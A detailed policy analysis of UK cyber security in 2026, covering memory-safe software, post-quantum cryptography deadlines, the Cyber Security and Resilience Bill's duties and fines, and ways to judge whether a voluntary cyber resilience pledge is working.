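In June, the heads of the cyber security agencies in the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the UK and four other countries, said AI would help defenders over time but was also speeding up attacks. In *The AI shift in cyber risk*, they said they expected it to transform both attack and defence within months. Over that period, a typical firm will gain more from installing AI-produced fixes than from buying an AI security product. A company with its own developers has more reason to invest in AI security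 tools, because it can use them to check code that nobody else will.

### Memory-safe systems

Ministers recommended memory-safe systems in May, but building them is mainly a job for software makers. In older languages such as C and C++, the programmer has to make sure that a program's data stays within the memory set aside for it. If a program reserves room for 16 characters and an attacker sends 200, the extra characters may overwrite neighbouring data. A skilled attacker can sometimes use this to make the computer run their own code.

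Memory-safe languages such as Rust, Java and Python prevent most errors of this kind by checking or restricting how programs use memory. Another approach, CHERI, builds the protection into the processor, which stops a program from accessing memory it has no permission to use. It can also divide software into compartments, so an attacker who takes over one compartment does not automatically control the rest.

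These methods would remove many flaws of the kind AI models are now finding, including ones nobody has discovered yet. They do not help against a stolen password, a badly configured server or an employee who pays a false invoice. Rewriting old software is also slow and expensive, and can introduce new mistakes.

Most businesses don't write their own operating systems, browsers or firewalls, so they can get memory safety only by choosing suppliers that provide it. According to Computer Weekly, the NCSC directed its appeal on memory safety to technology firms. A buyer can ask which parts of a product handle data from the internet, whether the maker wrote those parts in a memory-safe language, and when it will replace any that it did not. The maker should answer with a dated plan rather than a general assurance that it takes security seriously. These questions matter most for remote-access gateways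 and firewalls, which are directly exposed to attackers.

A firm that develops software can use a memory-safe language for new code and replace old components starting with the riskiest. Many business applications already use such languages, so there may be less to do than the May announcement implies. Other firms can leave memory safety until they next replace equipment or renew a contract, but closing unnecessary connections and testing backups are more urgent.

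### Moving to post-quantum cryptography

Encryption and digital signatures protect web connections, payments and software updates. Much of this protection relies on mathematical problems that ordinary computers cannot solve in any useful time. A large enough quantum computer could solve some of them. Post-quantum cryptography uses different problems that experts believe are too hard for both kinds of computer.

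Nobody has built a quantum computer that can break current encryption, but an attacker can record encrypted data now and decrypt it later. A company whose designs or medical records must stay secret for 20 years therefore has more reason to hurry than one whose data will be worthless in a month.

NCSC's *PQC migration roadmap unveiled* sets out three stages, and a summary by an Italian research institute, FBK's *NCSC*, lists the tasks in each.

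| Target | What an organisation should have done |
|---|---|
| 2028 | Found the systems that need new cryptography, made a first plan and told suppliers what it needs |
| 2031 | Moved its most important systems and prepared its infrastructure for the rest |
| 2035 | Moved all its systems, services and products |

The middle date is in practice the end of 2030. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC Post-Quantum Cryptography Advice* (2026), the NCSC wants organisations to aim to finish the highest-priority work by 1 January 2031.

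These dates became more pressing in December 2026. On 2 December, the US National Security Agency (NSA) said AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affected the security of some cryptography now in use. The NCSC responded by calling for urgent action in line with its existing timetable. The next day, Whitehouse confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that Whitehouse saw "no immediate threat" and did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery.

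On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the algorithms, but said the weaknesses did not affect the US post-quantum standards and were not an immediate threat to the public. They also now plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027 instead of several years from now, with critical systems finishing earlier.

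Some confusion arose because Anthropic had published separate research on post-quantum cryptography on 30 November. That research describes a theoretical quantum attack on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind two of the new standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The NCSC said an attacker would need resources "far beyond the capabilities of any realistic future computer" (Woollacott, 2026, *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*). Neither announcement is therefore a reason to delay moving to the new standards.

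It is harder to judge whether businesses should move as fast as the two AI companies. The companies know what the weaknesses are and have unusually valuable secrets to protect. Other firms don't know which of their systems are affected, and the NCSC has seen the evidence and has not changed its dates. But the two companies found weaknesses separately, which suggests that others could too, and according to the statement, American laboratories are not the only ones doing such research. Whitehouse's view that this will remain a matter for national security may not hold for several years.

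The sensible response is to keep the NCSC's final dates but start the first stage now. Most of the change will arrive through updates. Whitehouse said that about 70% of UK internet traffic already has post-quantum protection, and that people who use reputable services and automatically updated devices will get it without doing anything. But a firm cannot assume that 70% of its own connections are protected, because a few large services may account for much of the national figure.

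The firm should list where it uses encryption and digital signatures, how long each type of data must stay secret, and which supplier is responsible for the change to post-quantum cryptography. KBY Technologies suggests checking for TLS 1.3, the newer version of the standard that secures web connections. Post-quantum protection for those connections requires it. Equipment with a long life needs particular care, because a factory controller bought in 2027 could still be running in 2035. The buyer should get a written commitment that the maker will update its cryptography.

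New systems should also have cryptographic agility, the ability to replace one method of encryption with another without rebuilding everything around it. The NCSC's *Cryptographic agility* (2026) warns that cryptography is developing faster than people are used to. A firm can test its agility by changing the encryption on one service in a trial environment and recording what breaks. If the change requires a new product or depends on a supplier that no longer exists, the firm should put that service near the top of its migration plan.

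## Legal duties and government plans that go beyond the pledge

Signing the pledge and following most of the official advice on AI-enabled attacks are voluntary, but almost every employer must comply with data protection law. Operators of essential services have had further duties since 2018. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would tighten these duties and extend them to data centres, managed IT providers and some other suppliers. As of 5 December 2026, the Bill was close to becoming law, but its main requirements will probably not take full effect until 2028 or later. It would not cover most retailers and manufacturers.

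### Duties that already apply

Under the UK General Data Protection Regulation (UK GDPR), an organisation must protect the personal data it handles with measures that suit the risk. It must report a breach to the ICO within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk to people is high, it must tell them too. A company that processes data on behalf of others must tell those customers about a breach without undue delay. The maximum fine is £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The ICO fined Advanced and Capita under data protection law.

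According to a speech on the Bill reproduced by Westminster Brief, the Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018 (the 2018 regulations) apply to operators in energy, health, transport, drinking water and digital infrastructure, and to some digital service providers (cloud computing, search engines and online marketplaces). These organisations must take "appropriate and proportionate" security measures and report within 72 hours any incident that seriously affects their service.

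Since March 2025, financial rules have required banks, insurers and some other firms to show that they can keep disruption to important services, such as payments, within limits that each firm sets for itself. These firms must also report serious incidents to their regulators. A bank that signs the pledge will therefore have already done much of the work it asks of the board.

### Which organisations the Bill covers

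The Bill amends the 2018 regulations, so firms already subject to them keep their existing duties and gain some new ones. It also extends the regulations to data centres, managed service providers and critical suppliers, as MLex's *UK cyber bill document sets out proposed changes to NIS framework* (2026) reported when the Bill reached the House of Lords.

Data protection law applies to every organisation in this table that holds personal data, so the second column lists only additional rules.

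| Organisation | Additional rules now | Under the Bill | Main regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large water, energy, transport or health operator | 2018 regulations | Stricter reporting and higher maximum fines | Depends on the sector |
| Medium or large cloud service, search engine or online marketplace | 2018 regulations | The same, and must warn affected customers | ICO |
| Data centre above a set size | Usually none | Newly covered | Ofcom |
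| Medium or large managed IT provider | Usually none | Newly covered | ICO |
| Small IT provider or other supplier | Usually none | Covered only if a regulator designates it as critical | The regulator that designates it |
| Bank or insurer | Financial rules | Little change | Financial regulators |
| Retailer, carmaker or food producer | Usually none | Usually not covered | ICO, for personal data |

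A managed service provider connects to a customer's systems to look after its IT on an ongoing basis. This would normally include a company that runs a help desk or monitors a client's network, but not a shop that only sells laptops. The size limit excludes most providers with fewer than 50 staff. Kanishka Narayan, now the AI minister, told MPs in February that size was an imperfect guide to risk and that the rules on critical suppliers could bring in smaller providers, according to Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Fourth sitting) Debate* (2026).

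Under the Bill as introduced in November 2025, a regulator could designate a supplier only if it served a regulated organisation directly and an attack on it could significantly affect the economy or society. A two-person company that maintains the control software for several water companies might meet that test, but the caterer at their head offices would not.

Data centres are subject to the legal duties if their computing equipment can draw at least one megawatt of power, or at least ten megawatts if the centre serves only its owner. Most firms with a server room are far below both thresholds.

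### Security duties, reporting and fines

Under both the 2018 regulations and the Bill, firms must work out which measures their risks call for and be able to justify them, whereas Cyber Essentials sets out a short list of technical controls. Regulators could inspect a firm before anything had gone wrong, according to SC Media UK's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*. In the same article, Tracey Hannan-Jones of UBDS Digital says firms would have to "actively assess and manage cyber risks from suppliers, not simply document them". A signatory that has audited its suppliers for the pledge will have done some of this work already, but it would need more than a list of certificates.

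Changes to the reporting rules would require a firm to send its regulator a basic notification within 24 hours of becoming aware of an incident and a fuller report within 72 hours, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). The NCSC would receive both. Firms would also have to report some significant incidents that had not yet disrupted a service, such as an intruder gaining control of important systems.

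Early Warning could make the 24-hour limit harder to meet. A firm that leaves an alert unread for a week may struggle to persuade a regulator that it only became aware of the incident when someone opened the message. A regulated firm therefore has a legal as well as a practical reason to check alerts at weekends.

As introduced, the Bill set two main levels of fine. For serious failures, such as not reporting an incident, the maximum was £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever was higher. For lesser ones, such as not registering with the regulator, it was £10 million or 2%. Disobeying a national security order from ministers could bring a fine of up to £17 million or 10% of turnover. The 2018 regulations already allow fines of up to £17 million, so for firms they cover, the 4% limit raises the maximum only if turnover is above £425 million.

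### How close the Bill is to becoming law

The Commons passed the Bill on 16 June 2026, and the Lords committee stage took place on 1 and 3 September, according to UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*. Martin (2026), in *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn*, reported that peers defeated the government twice in October, voting for regular reviews of whether the law was fit for purpose and for a register of foreign powers that pose a cyber threat to Britain.

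MPs considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and peers were due to respond to the Commons' changes on 7 December. Once the two Houses settle their last differences, the Bill can receive Royal Assent and become an Act. The government won a Commons vote on 24 November by 278 to 93, according to Ayes and Noes' *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems)* (2026), so any further delay is more likely to come from the Lords.

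Some published timetables for Royal Assent are wrong. Hannan-Jones told SC Media UK that it might not come until the end of 2027, but that forecast is based on the Bill still going through Commons stages that it finished in June.

Most of the duties will not come into force at Royal Assent, because ministers must first consult on and pass secondary legislation. This will settle details such as how serious an incident must be before a firm has to report it. Reports in July said enforcement was expected in 2028, and the security company NCC Group has since told SC Media UK that it expects the rules to be fully in force by 2028 to 2029. A three-year supplier contract signed in early 2027 would run into 2030, past both dates, so regulated firms should start asking for prompt incident reports and audit rights in new contracts now.

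### The October measures on AI and the amendment that followed

The government announced measures against AI risks on 12 October 2026. Woollacott (2026) reports in *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that Narayan warned a major attack on the UK, similar to a recent breach of Australian healthcare systems, was "likely, if not inevitable".

Most of the measures concern the government's own systems. Narayan (2026) reports in *Artificial Intelligence Policy* that officials in two pilots used AI to find and address 1,352 vulnerabilities in 18 departments' code, and that the government is extending the work. This should make public services safer, but private companies do not get the same help with their code. The government is also planning how to respond when AI agents cause serious harm. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) says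 such an incident could spread faster and further than those governments usually deal with. Neither the work on government code nor the response planning yet requires businesses to do anything.

The government's promise to strengthen the Bill may eventually lead to binding duties on businesses. Ministers wanted to find out about near misses, in which an AI system almost causes harm, as well as actual incidents. On 19 October the government tabled an amendment meant to help it understand how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats. Secondary legislation and a consultation with industry would follow, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*.

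The Conservative opposition had proposed something similar in February. Its amendment would have required firms reporting an incident to say whether it involved a type of AI failure new to their sector, even if they had prevented the harm (TheyWorkForYou, *Clause 15*, 2026).

The government's amendment may reach much further than that. Smith (2026) objects in an opinion article, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, that ministers would gain broad powers to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require them to test their models and penalise those that refused. An AI developer might count as a critical supplier to an energy company that used its model. Smith also complains that Parliament had very little time to examine the clause, because the government tabled it just before the last main stage for amendments.

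Smith's complaint about scrutiny is fair, since ministers announced on 12 October that they were considering changes and tabled a clause a week later. The clause creates a power to make rules, so its effect on firms will depend on the secondary legislation.

Smith also worries that regulation could delay British access to the best models, which defenders need. The article cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI that found companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU, compared with the US. Those delays came before the amendment, so they cannot show what effect it would have.

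For now, a regulated firm that uses AI agents should keep records of what each agent did and which systems it could access, because the firm would need them to investigate any incident, whatever the final rules require.

### A regional water company

The 2018 regulations already apply to a company that supplies drinking water to 1.2 million people, because their threshold for water suppliers is 200,000 people. The company must secure the systems its water supply depends on, whether or not it signs the pledge.

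Suppose a water company's staff discover at 6pm on a Friday that an intruder has administrator access to the network that controls its pumps. The company might not have to report this under the 2018 regulations, because the intruder has not affected the water supply, but it probably would under the Bill. The first notification would be due by 6pm on Saturday and the full report by 6pm on Monday, so the company would need somebody who can write and approve a notification at the weekend. If its turnover were £600 million, the maximum fine for failing to report would be £24 million, compared with £17 million today.

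The water company may also have to replace some of its technology. In August the government proposed powers to order essential services to stop using products from suppliers it considers a national security risk, according to MLex's *Tech suppliers tied to ‘hostile states’ face UK block* (2026). Grace Carter of the software company Elastic told SC Media UK that the law would not define a high-risk supplier, so security chiefs cannot tell in advance which products they might lose. The company can still prepare by finding out which of its control systems come from a single maker and how long it would take to replace them.

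### A managed IT provider

An IT company with 120 staff runs the networks of 80 clients, including two hospitals. At present its main legal duties come from data protection law and its contracts. The Bill would extend the ICO's supervision of the company beyond personal data to the security of its services.

If criminals took over the tool the company uses to manage clients' computers, the company would have to notify the ICO within 24 hours and send a full report within 72. It would then have to identify the clients the attack was likely to have harmed, tell them what had happened and keep them informed. It should warn them without waiting for the full report. If the attackers had reached clients' personal data, UK GDPR would already require the company to tell those clients without undue delay, and those clients would need time to meet their own 72-hour deadline.

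A genuine warning can look like a phishing email, since both may tell people to change their passwords. Business Quarter reports that Exclaimer, which sells email software, recommends agreeing on trusted channels in advance and giving customers an independent way to check that a warning is real. The IT company could, for example, give each client a phone number to keep on paper.

With 20 staff instead of 120, the same company would probably fall outside the Bill unless a regulator designated it as a critical supplier. The hospitals would depend on it just as much, so they may write similar duties into its contract. A small provider with clients in health, energy or water is likely to be asked how quickly it could report an attack.

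### A large retailer

A supermarket or clothing chain would normally fall outside the Bill. Ministers told MPs that food suppliers, carmakers and supermarkets should all protect themselves, but that the law should focus on services to which people have little or no alternative, according to Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Sixth sitting)*. For businesses outside the Bill, they pointed instead to the October 2025 letter that led to the pledge.

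This leaves a company such as Marks and Spencer with the pledge and data protection law. It would have to tell the ICO if criminals stole its customers' details, but it might have no duty to tell a cyber regulator about an attack that stopped its warehouses for three weeks without compromising any personal data. A listed company may still have to inform investors of such an attack.

Parts of a retail group may still fall under other rules. A website where other businesses sell to the public may count as an online marketplace under the 2018 regulations, and a retailer's banking arm must follow financial rules. The outside company that runs the group's IT may also fall under the Bill. A general counsel should therefore check each business in the group separately.

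The government's argument works well for shoppers, who can usually go elsewhere if one chain closes its website, but less well for the wider economy. Jaguar Land Rover's customers could buy other cars, but its suppliers could not easily find another buyer for their parts, and the government ended up guaranteeing a loan. In November the House of Lords National Resilience Committee called the Bill's scope limited and urged ministers to widen cyber regulation, Martin reported. As introduced, the Bill allows ministers to add sectors through secondary legislation, so a future government could bring in food or manufacturing without another Act.

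### The National Cyber Action Plan

By 5 December the government had not published the delayed National Cyber Action Plan. In early November, sources expected it mid-month, but the target slipped to 9 December, two days after the Lords were due to return to the Bill. The action plan published in January 2026, which several articles mention, is a separate document about the government's own cyber security.

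Little is known about what the government will ask businesses to do under the new plan. In October, Narayan said it would set out the government's approach to cyber security "for the age of AI" and include a national call to action for all organisations. As well as the plan, Osborne Clarke's note mentions new measures against cyber crime in the National Security Bill. It also describes Cyber Shield, a project announced in July in which the NCSC and government will work with industry to find vulnerabilities and coordinate the response to attacks using AI.

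When the plan appears, firms should check whether it changes the pledge's three actions, offers money or services they could use, or proposes duties for sectors outside the Bill. A call to action would not bind anyone by itself, and new duties would still need legislation. Firms have no reason to wait for the plan before working on backups or patching.

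## Judging whether the pledge is working

More than 230 organisations had signed the pledge by 3 November 2026, according to DCMS, but that total doesn't show whether they are keeping it. The government does not audit signatories, and their first annual updates are not due until 2027. Outsiders can still check a good deal, starting with who has signed.

### Who signed at the launch

Fewer than 15 FTSE 350 companies were among the founding signatories on 7 July, The Record reported. That is about 4% of the index. Ministers had written to all 350 companies almost nine months earlier, and in the pledge's information pack the UK government describes industry's response to that letter as "excellent". DSIT did not reply when The Record asked whether it considered the turnout strong.

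The Record counted 70 founding signatories, while the government's launch notice, reprinted in IFA Magazine, said "more than 60". The signatories included Aviva, the London Stock Exchange Group and Marks and Spencer. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Launches Cyber Resilience Pledge, Claiming 60+ Signatories* also lists Nationwide, ITV, Microsoft UK and Cloudflare.

Twenty of the 70 founding signatories were strategic suppliers to the government. Officials had invited them to sign through a separate Government Cyber Charter, which covers the obligations of companies that deliver critical services to the state. DSIT did not say whether signing affects government contracts, so it is unclear how free these companies felt to refuse, and the number of true volunteers may be as low as 50.

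### How the list has grown

| Date | Signatories | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 7 July 2026 | 60 to 70 | Launch counts |
| 20 July 2026 | About 95 to 105 | Launch counts plus listed additions |
| 15 September 2026 | More than 140 | DCMS |
| 6 October 2026 | About 160 to 170 | Launch counts plus listed additions |
| 3 November 2026 | More than 230 | DCMS |

About 100 organisations joined in the three months after the launch, and at least 60 more joined in the next four weeks. Either sign-ups sped up sharply in October or DCMS counts declarations before it adds the names to its list. Free certification for signatories' suppliers is unlikely to explain the jump, since DCMS announced the offer on the same day as the new total.

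Early reports of which companies had not signed the pledge are now out of date. On 9 July, SC Media listed Harrods, Co-op and Jaguar Land Rover, which all suffered attacks in 2025, as notable absences. The UK government added 25 organisations to its list on 20 July, including Harrods and Tesco. Whitbread, PwC, Toyota (GB) and BT had joined by early October. Neither Co-op nor Jaguar Land Rover is among the additions named up to 6 October.

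The government named 97 organisations in its notes on changes to the list between 10 July and 6 October. Their names alone give a rough idea of what they do:

| Type of organisation | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Has "cyber", "security" or a similar word in its name | 20 | 21% |
| Other IT, telecoms and consultancy firms, and a few whose business is unclear | 62 | 64% |
| Businesses and public bodies in other sectors | 15 | 15% |

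More of the organisations sell security services than the first row shows, because specialists such as Bridewell and Socura are counted in the second. The last row includes two retailers, a port, an energy company, a drug maker and a district council. Only about 20 of the 97 organisations appear to be large employers, although the government designed the pledge mainly for medium and large ones.

Security firms have a commercial reason to sign. The Record made this point about three small consultancies among the founding signatories, whose services closely match what the pledge asks for. A consultancy with two directors and a dozen suppliers can also carry out the actions in a few days. Its signature is genuine but does much less for national resilience than that of a supermarket chain with thousands of suppliers, even though each counts as one signatory.

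Take-up among large listed companies has risen slightly. Eight of the later signatories are London-listed groups of roughly FTSE 350 size: Tesco, BT, Whitbread, Hikma, Harbour Energy, Serco, Future and Auction Technology Group. Even if all eight are in the FTSE 350, no more than about 22 of its members (6%) had signed by early October.

In the information pack, the government quotes the NCSC's view that the three actions would have a material effect on the economy's resilience "if applied at scale". Even if all 230 signatories were medium or large businesses, the pledge would cover 0.5% of the UK's total of about 46,800 such businesses. Signatories can reach many more firms through their suppliers, so the supplier action matters most for any national effect.

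### What the government can check

In the information pack's timetable, officials confirm every dated step, from joining Early Warning to publishing the annual update, but the pack also says that "there is no formal assurance mechanism". These statements are consistent only if officials can confirm a step by accepting the firm's word for it.

Officials can check registrations and published declarations, but not whether directors paid attention to their training, whether the supplier audit covered the whole supply chain, or whether the board had good reasons for exempting a supplier. These parts of the pledge take the most work and are the most likely to reduce harm.

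A firm that fails to complete an action may withdraw or be removed from the pledge, but the government has not said how long it would wait or whether it would announce a removal. Up to 6 October, its notes on changes to the list of signatories show only additions. Every founding signatory should have published its declaration at least a month before that date. Either they all did, or DCMS was allowing more time or not removing firms that had missed the deadline.

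Anyone monitoring the scheme should keep dated copies of the list, since a name could disappear without explanation. The dates also help when a firm's declaration is undated. The firm must have signed before the government could list it, so the listing date gives the latest possible deadline for each step.

| Added to the list | Examples | Declaration online by | Directors trained by | First update by |
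|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 July 2026 | Marks and Spencer, Capita | 7 September 2026 | 7 October 2026 | 7 July 2027 |
| 20 July 2026 | Tesco, Harrods | 20 September 2026 | 20 October 2026 | 20 July 2027 |
| 14 September 2026 | PwC, Toyota (GB) | 14 November 2026 | 14 December 2026 | 14 September 2027 |
| 6 October 2026 | BT, Hikma | 6 December 2026 | 6 January 2027 | 6 October 2027 |

By 5 December, between 140 and 150 organisations should have had a declaration on their websites. Mott MacDonald has published one, but one example doesn't show how many others have. At three minutes per website, one person could check all 150 in a working day.

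The checker should record where the declaration is, when it first appeared and whether the firm has altered the UK government's standard text. A company could, for example, leave out the supplier audit or change "all actions" to "relevant actions". If the checker can't find a declaration, it is fair to ask the company before concluding that it has broken its promise, because some firms put such documents on obscure pages of their websites.

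DCMS could do the same check and publish the results. Its September and November announcements give the number of signatories but not how many have completed each step. If officials are confirming the steps as planned, they already have most of the information needed to add a column for each step to the public list.

### No enforcement

Critics have focused on the lack of enforcement. A company can sign, get the publicity and do very little, and customers may be unable to tell it from one that has spent months meeting its commitments.

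In the government's defence, it has said from the start that the pledge is voluntary. Penalties would need a legal basis and inspectors, and would probably put off companies unsure whether they could finish a large supplier audit. A public promise can influence a company without penalties, because its chair will not want to explain to a journalist or a major customer why the company ignored it.

This defence works only if somebody checks what firms publish. The declarations are almost identical, so the annual updates will be the real test. A firm that reports how many critical suppliers it has checked gives its customers something to question. If most updates are vague and nobody objects, careful firms will have little reason to publish more than careless ones.

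### Whether large firms already do more

MacColl, the RUSI researcher, thought the number of signatories at launch was low. He told The Record that he would be "relatively surprised" if most FTSE 350 companies did not already meet a standard equivalent to Cyber Essentials. If he is right, some large companies may have held back because they see no benefit in promising to do what they already do, rather than because they neglect security.

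That is a good reason not to use the list as a ranking of security. But the pledge covers boards and suppliers, and a company's own certificate shows little about either. The latest Breaches Survey found gaps in both areas at many large businesses, though it does not report on the FTSE 350 separately.

Low turnout could also have causes unrelated to companies' current security. A general counsel may dislike an open-ended public promise to audit an "entire supply chain", especially if the firm has 20,000 suppliers. DCMS could learn more by asking companies that declined why they did than by announcing another total of signatories.

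### Capita and the value of a signature

Capita signed the pledge less than a year after the ICO fined it £14 million over its 2023 breach. Critics say this shows that anyone can join, and they are right that the pledge has no entry test. But a ban on recently breached companies would also have excluded Marks and Spencer.

Capita's first update should show whether signing the pledge made any difference at the company. For example, Capita could report whether it now shares penetration test results across the whole organisation, which was one of the lessons the ICO drew from the attack.

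### A substitute for regulation, or a step towards it

A voluntary scheme can let ministers appear to act while they put off legislation. There is some evidence of this in the debates on the Bill, where ministers pointed businesses outside its scope to the October letter.

MacColl suggested that low uptake might lead to regulation, saying the government has "almost given the private sector enough rope to hang itself with". He described a pattern in UK cyber policy that runs from consultation and research to a code of practice, then a voluntary pledge, and finally regulation. If too few companies sign, ministers can argue that they tried persuasion and it failed.

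The pledge fits the pattern so far, since the Code came before it and the government may revise the actions after a year. But ministers have not said what level of take-up would lead them to legislate. Without a published target, they could call 230 signatories a success or a failure to suit the policy they preferred. A target such as half of the FTSE 350 by July 2027 would make it much harder to redefine success afterwards.

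Jones (2026), in *UK to enact ransomware payments ban for public sector and critical infrastructure*, reports that the government will also require medium and large businesses to report attacks. That requirement should reach many firms outside the Bill, but it would not make them carry out the pledge's three actions, so it does not show whether the pledge itself is leading to regulation.

### Criticism from peers and MPs in November

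The most severe parliamentary criticism came on 16 November from the House of Lords National Resilience Committee, which was examining national emergencies of all kinds. The committee's *Are we ready?* concludes that businesses "sit on the fringes" of resilience planning. It recommends a statutory duty on public and private organisations to run regular stress tests, rehearsing their response to a serious disruption. The committee's *Government must act urgently to prepare UK for growing risks* (2026) also calls for proportionate resilience requirements for businesses.

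Martin reports that peers said the government "appears complacent". Paddy McGuinness, a former deputy national security adviser, told the committee, he reports, that the government's plans were inadequate given the severity of the cyber threat. The Cabinet Office replied that it would review the report carefully and was already working across government and society to improve resilience.

These criticisms concern the government's overall approach rather than the pledge itself, but the proposed stress tests overlap with the pledge. Signatories promise to carry out the Code, which includes rehearsing their response to an attack every year. The committee would make a similar exercise compulsory, including for many organisations that have not signed. It puts the yearly cost of recovering from attacks at £14.7 billion, which is KPMG's doubtful estimate again, but its case does not depend on that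 figure.

A survey of MPs published by NCC Group around the same time found similar concern. *Government slammed for ‘complacent’ cyber resilience stance* (Kelly, 2026) reports that 51% of the MPs surveyed believed the country was failing to keep pace with rising cyber risks, and 47% thought it was badly unprepared for a major attack on critical infrastructure. NCC Group sells security services and benefits from such concern. The answers show that MPs are worried and might support stricter rules, but they don't measure how well businesses are protected, and neither finding concerns the pledge.

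### The American Secure by Design pledge

The US agency CISA launched a comparable scheme, the Secure by Design pledge, in May 2024 with 68 software makers. Signatories promised to work towards seven goals within a year, including wider use of multi-factor authentication, fewer default passwords and a public policy for people who report vulnerabilities. The pledge was also voluntary, and companies could choose how to show their progress.

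Outsiders could check some of those goals themselves by reading a company's published reporting policy or seeing whether a new product came with a default password. But only the company knew what proportion of its customers used multi-factor authentication, and outsiders could not compare firms that measured it differently.

Even visible improvements were hard to attribute to the pledge. Amazon Web Services, one of the first signatories, began requiring multi-factor authentication for the most powerful accounts on its cloud service in 2024, but it had announced the plan in October 2023, seven months before the pledge existed.

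The British pledge is in one respect harder to verify than the American one, because it mostly concerns boards and contracts, while the American pledge concerned products that customers and researchers could test. But the British pledge has firmer deadlines for some steps. To avoid the problem with Amazon's example, a British signatory's first update should separate what it was already doing, what it had already planned and what it started after signing.

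### Measuring supplier certification

The share of a signatory's suppliers that hold Cyber Essentials certification is the most practical measure of the pledge's effect. It relates directly to the pledge's third action, and IASME has the certification records needed to calculate it.

Each signatory would need to know what percentage of its suppliers were certified around the day it signed, and the percentage for the same suppliers a year later. If the list changed, a firm could raise its percentage just by dropping uncertified suppliers. Critical suppliers should have a separate figure.

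Anyone judging the result also has to allow for growth that would have happened without the pledge. The number of basic certificates issued across the UK rose by almost 20% in the year to June 2026. Suppose 200 of a signatory's 1,000 suppliers were certified when it signed. At the national rate of growth, about 240 would be certified a year later. If 300 were certified instead, only about 60 of the 100 extra certificates could be due to the pledge.

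Similar companies that have not signed would give a better comparison than the national rate, since they may deal with the same kinds of supplier. Companies that sign a year later might be the best comparison group, because their willingness to sign should make them more like the early signatories than firms that never sign. IASME or DCMS could publish combined results without identifying any company or supplier.

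### Measuring attacks and recovery

Fewer successful attacks would be stronger evidence than more certificates, but the scheme still has too few signatories to show a modest effect. In KPMG's model, about 11% of large businesses suffer a significant attack each year. If all 230 signatories were large, about 25 would be hit each year if the pledge made no difference, and about 13 if it halved the risk. A comparison with 230 similar non-signatories could only just distinguish a gap of that size from chance.

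A more realistic effect, such as a one-quarter reduction in significant attacks, would be harder to detect. DCMS would need about 1,800 firms in each group to have a good chance of detecting it in one year. Many signatories are small and have a lower initial risk, so the number needed would be higher. Several years of data would help, though changes in attackers' use of AI could affect the two groups differently over that time.

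Signatories could appear to do worse at first. A firm that joins Early Warning may discover an infection it would otherwise have missed, and a better-trained board may be more willing to report it. The planned reporting requirement could reduce this problem because it would apply equally to medium and large firms whether or not they have signed. It would not eliminate the problem, because firms cannot report attacks they have not noticed.

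Early Warning could provide a quicker measure. If the same exposed weakness appears in a firm's alerts for several weeks, the firm has probably not fixed it. The NCSC could compare how long weaknesses last at signatories and at similar users of the service that have not signed. Hundreds of alerts would give a clearer result than a few serious attacks, and would show whether firms act on warnings, not just whether they have registered.

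The time an attacked firm takes to restore customers' access to its main services would be more informative than the number of attacks. Boards following the Code should prepare to recover from attacks as well as prevent them, so the pledge might shorten a shutdown from three weeks to three days, which a count of incidents would not show. DCMS could collect recovery times from signatories now. If ministers include a question about recovery when they write the rules for the new attack reports, it could use those reports for comparison.
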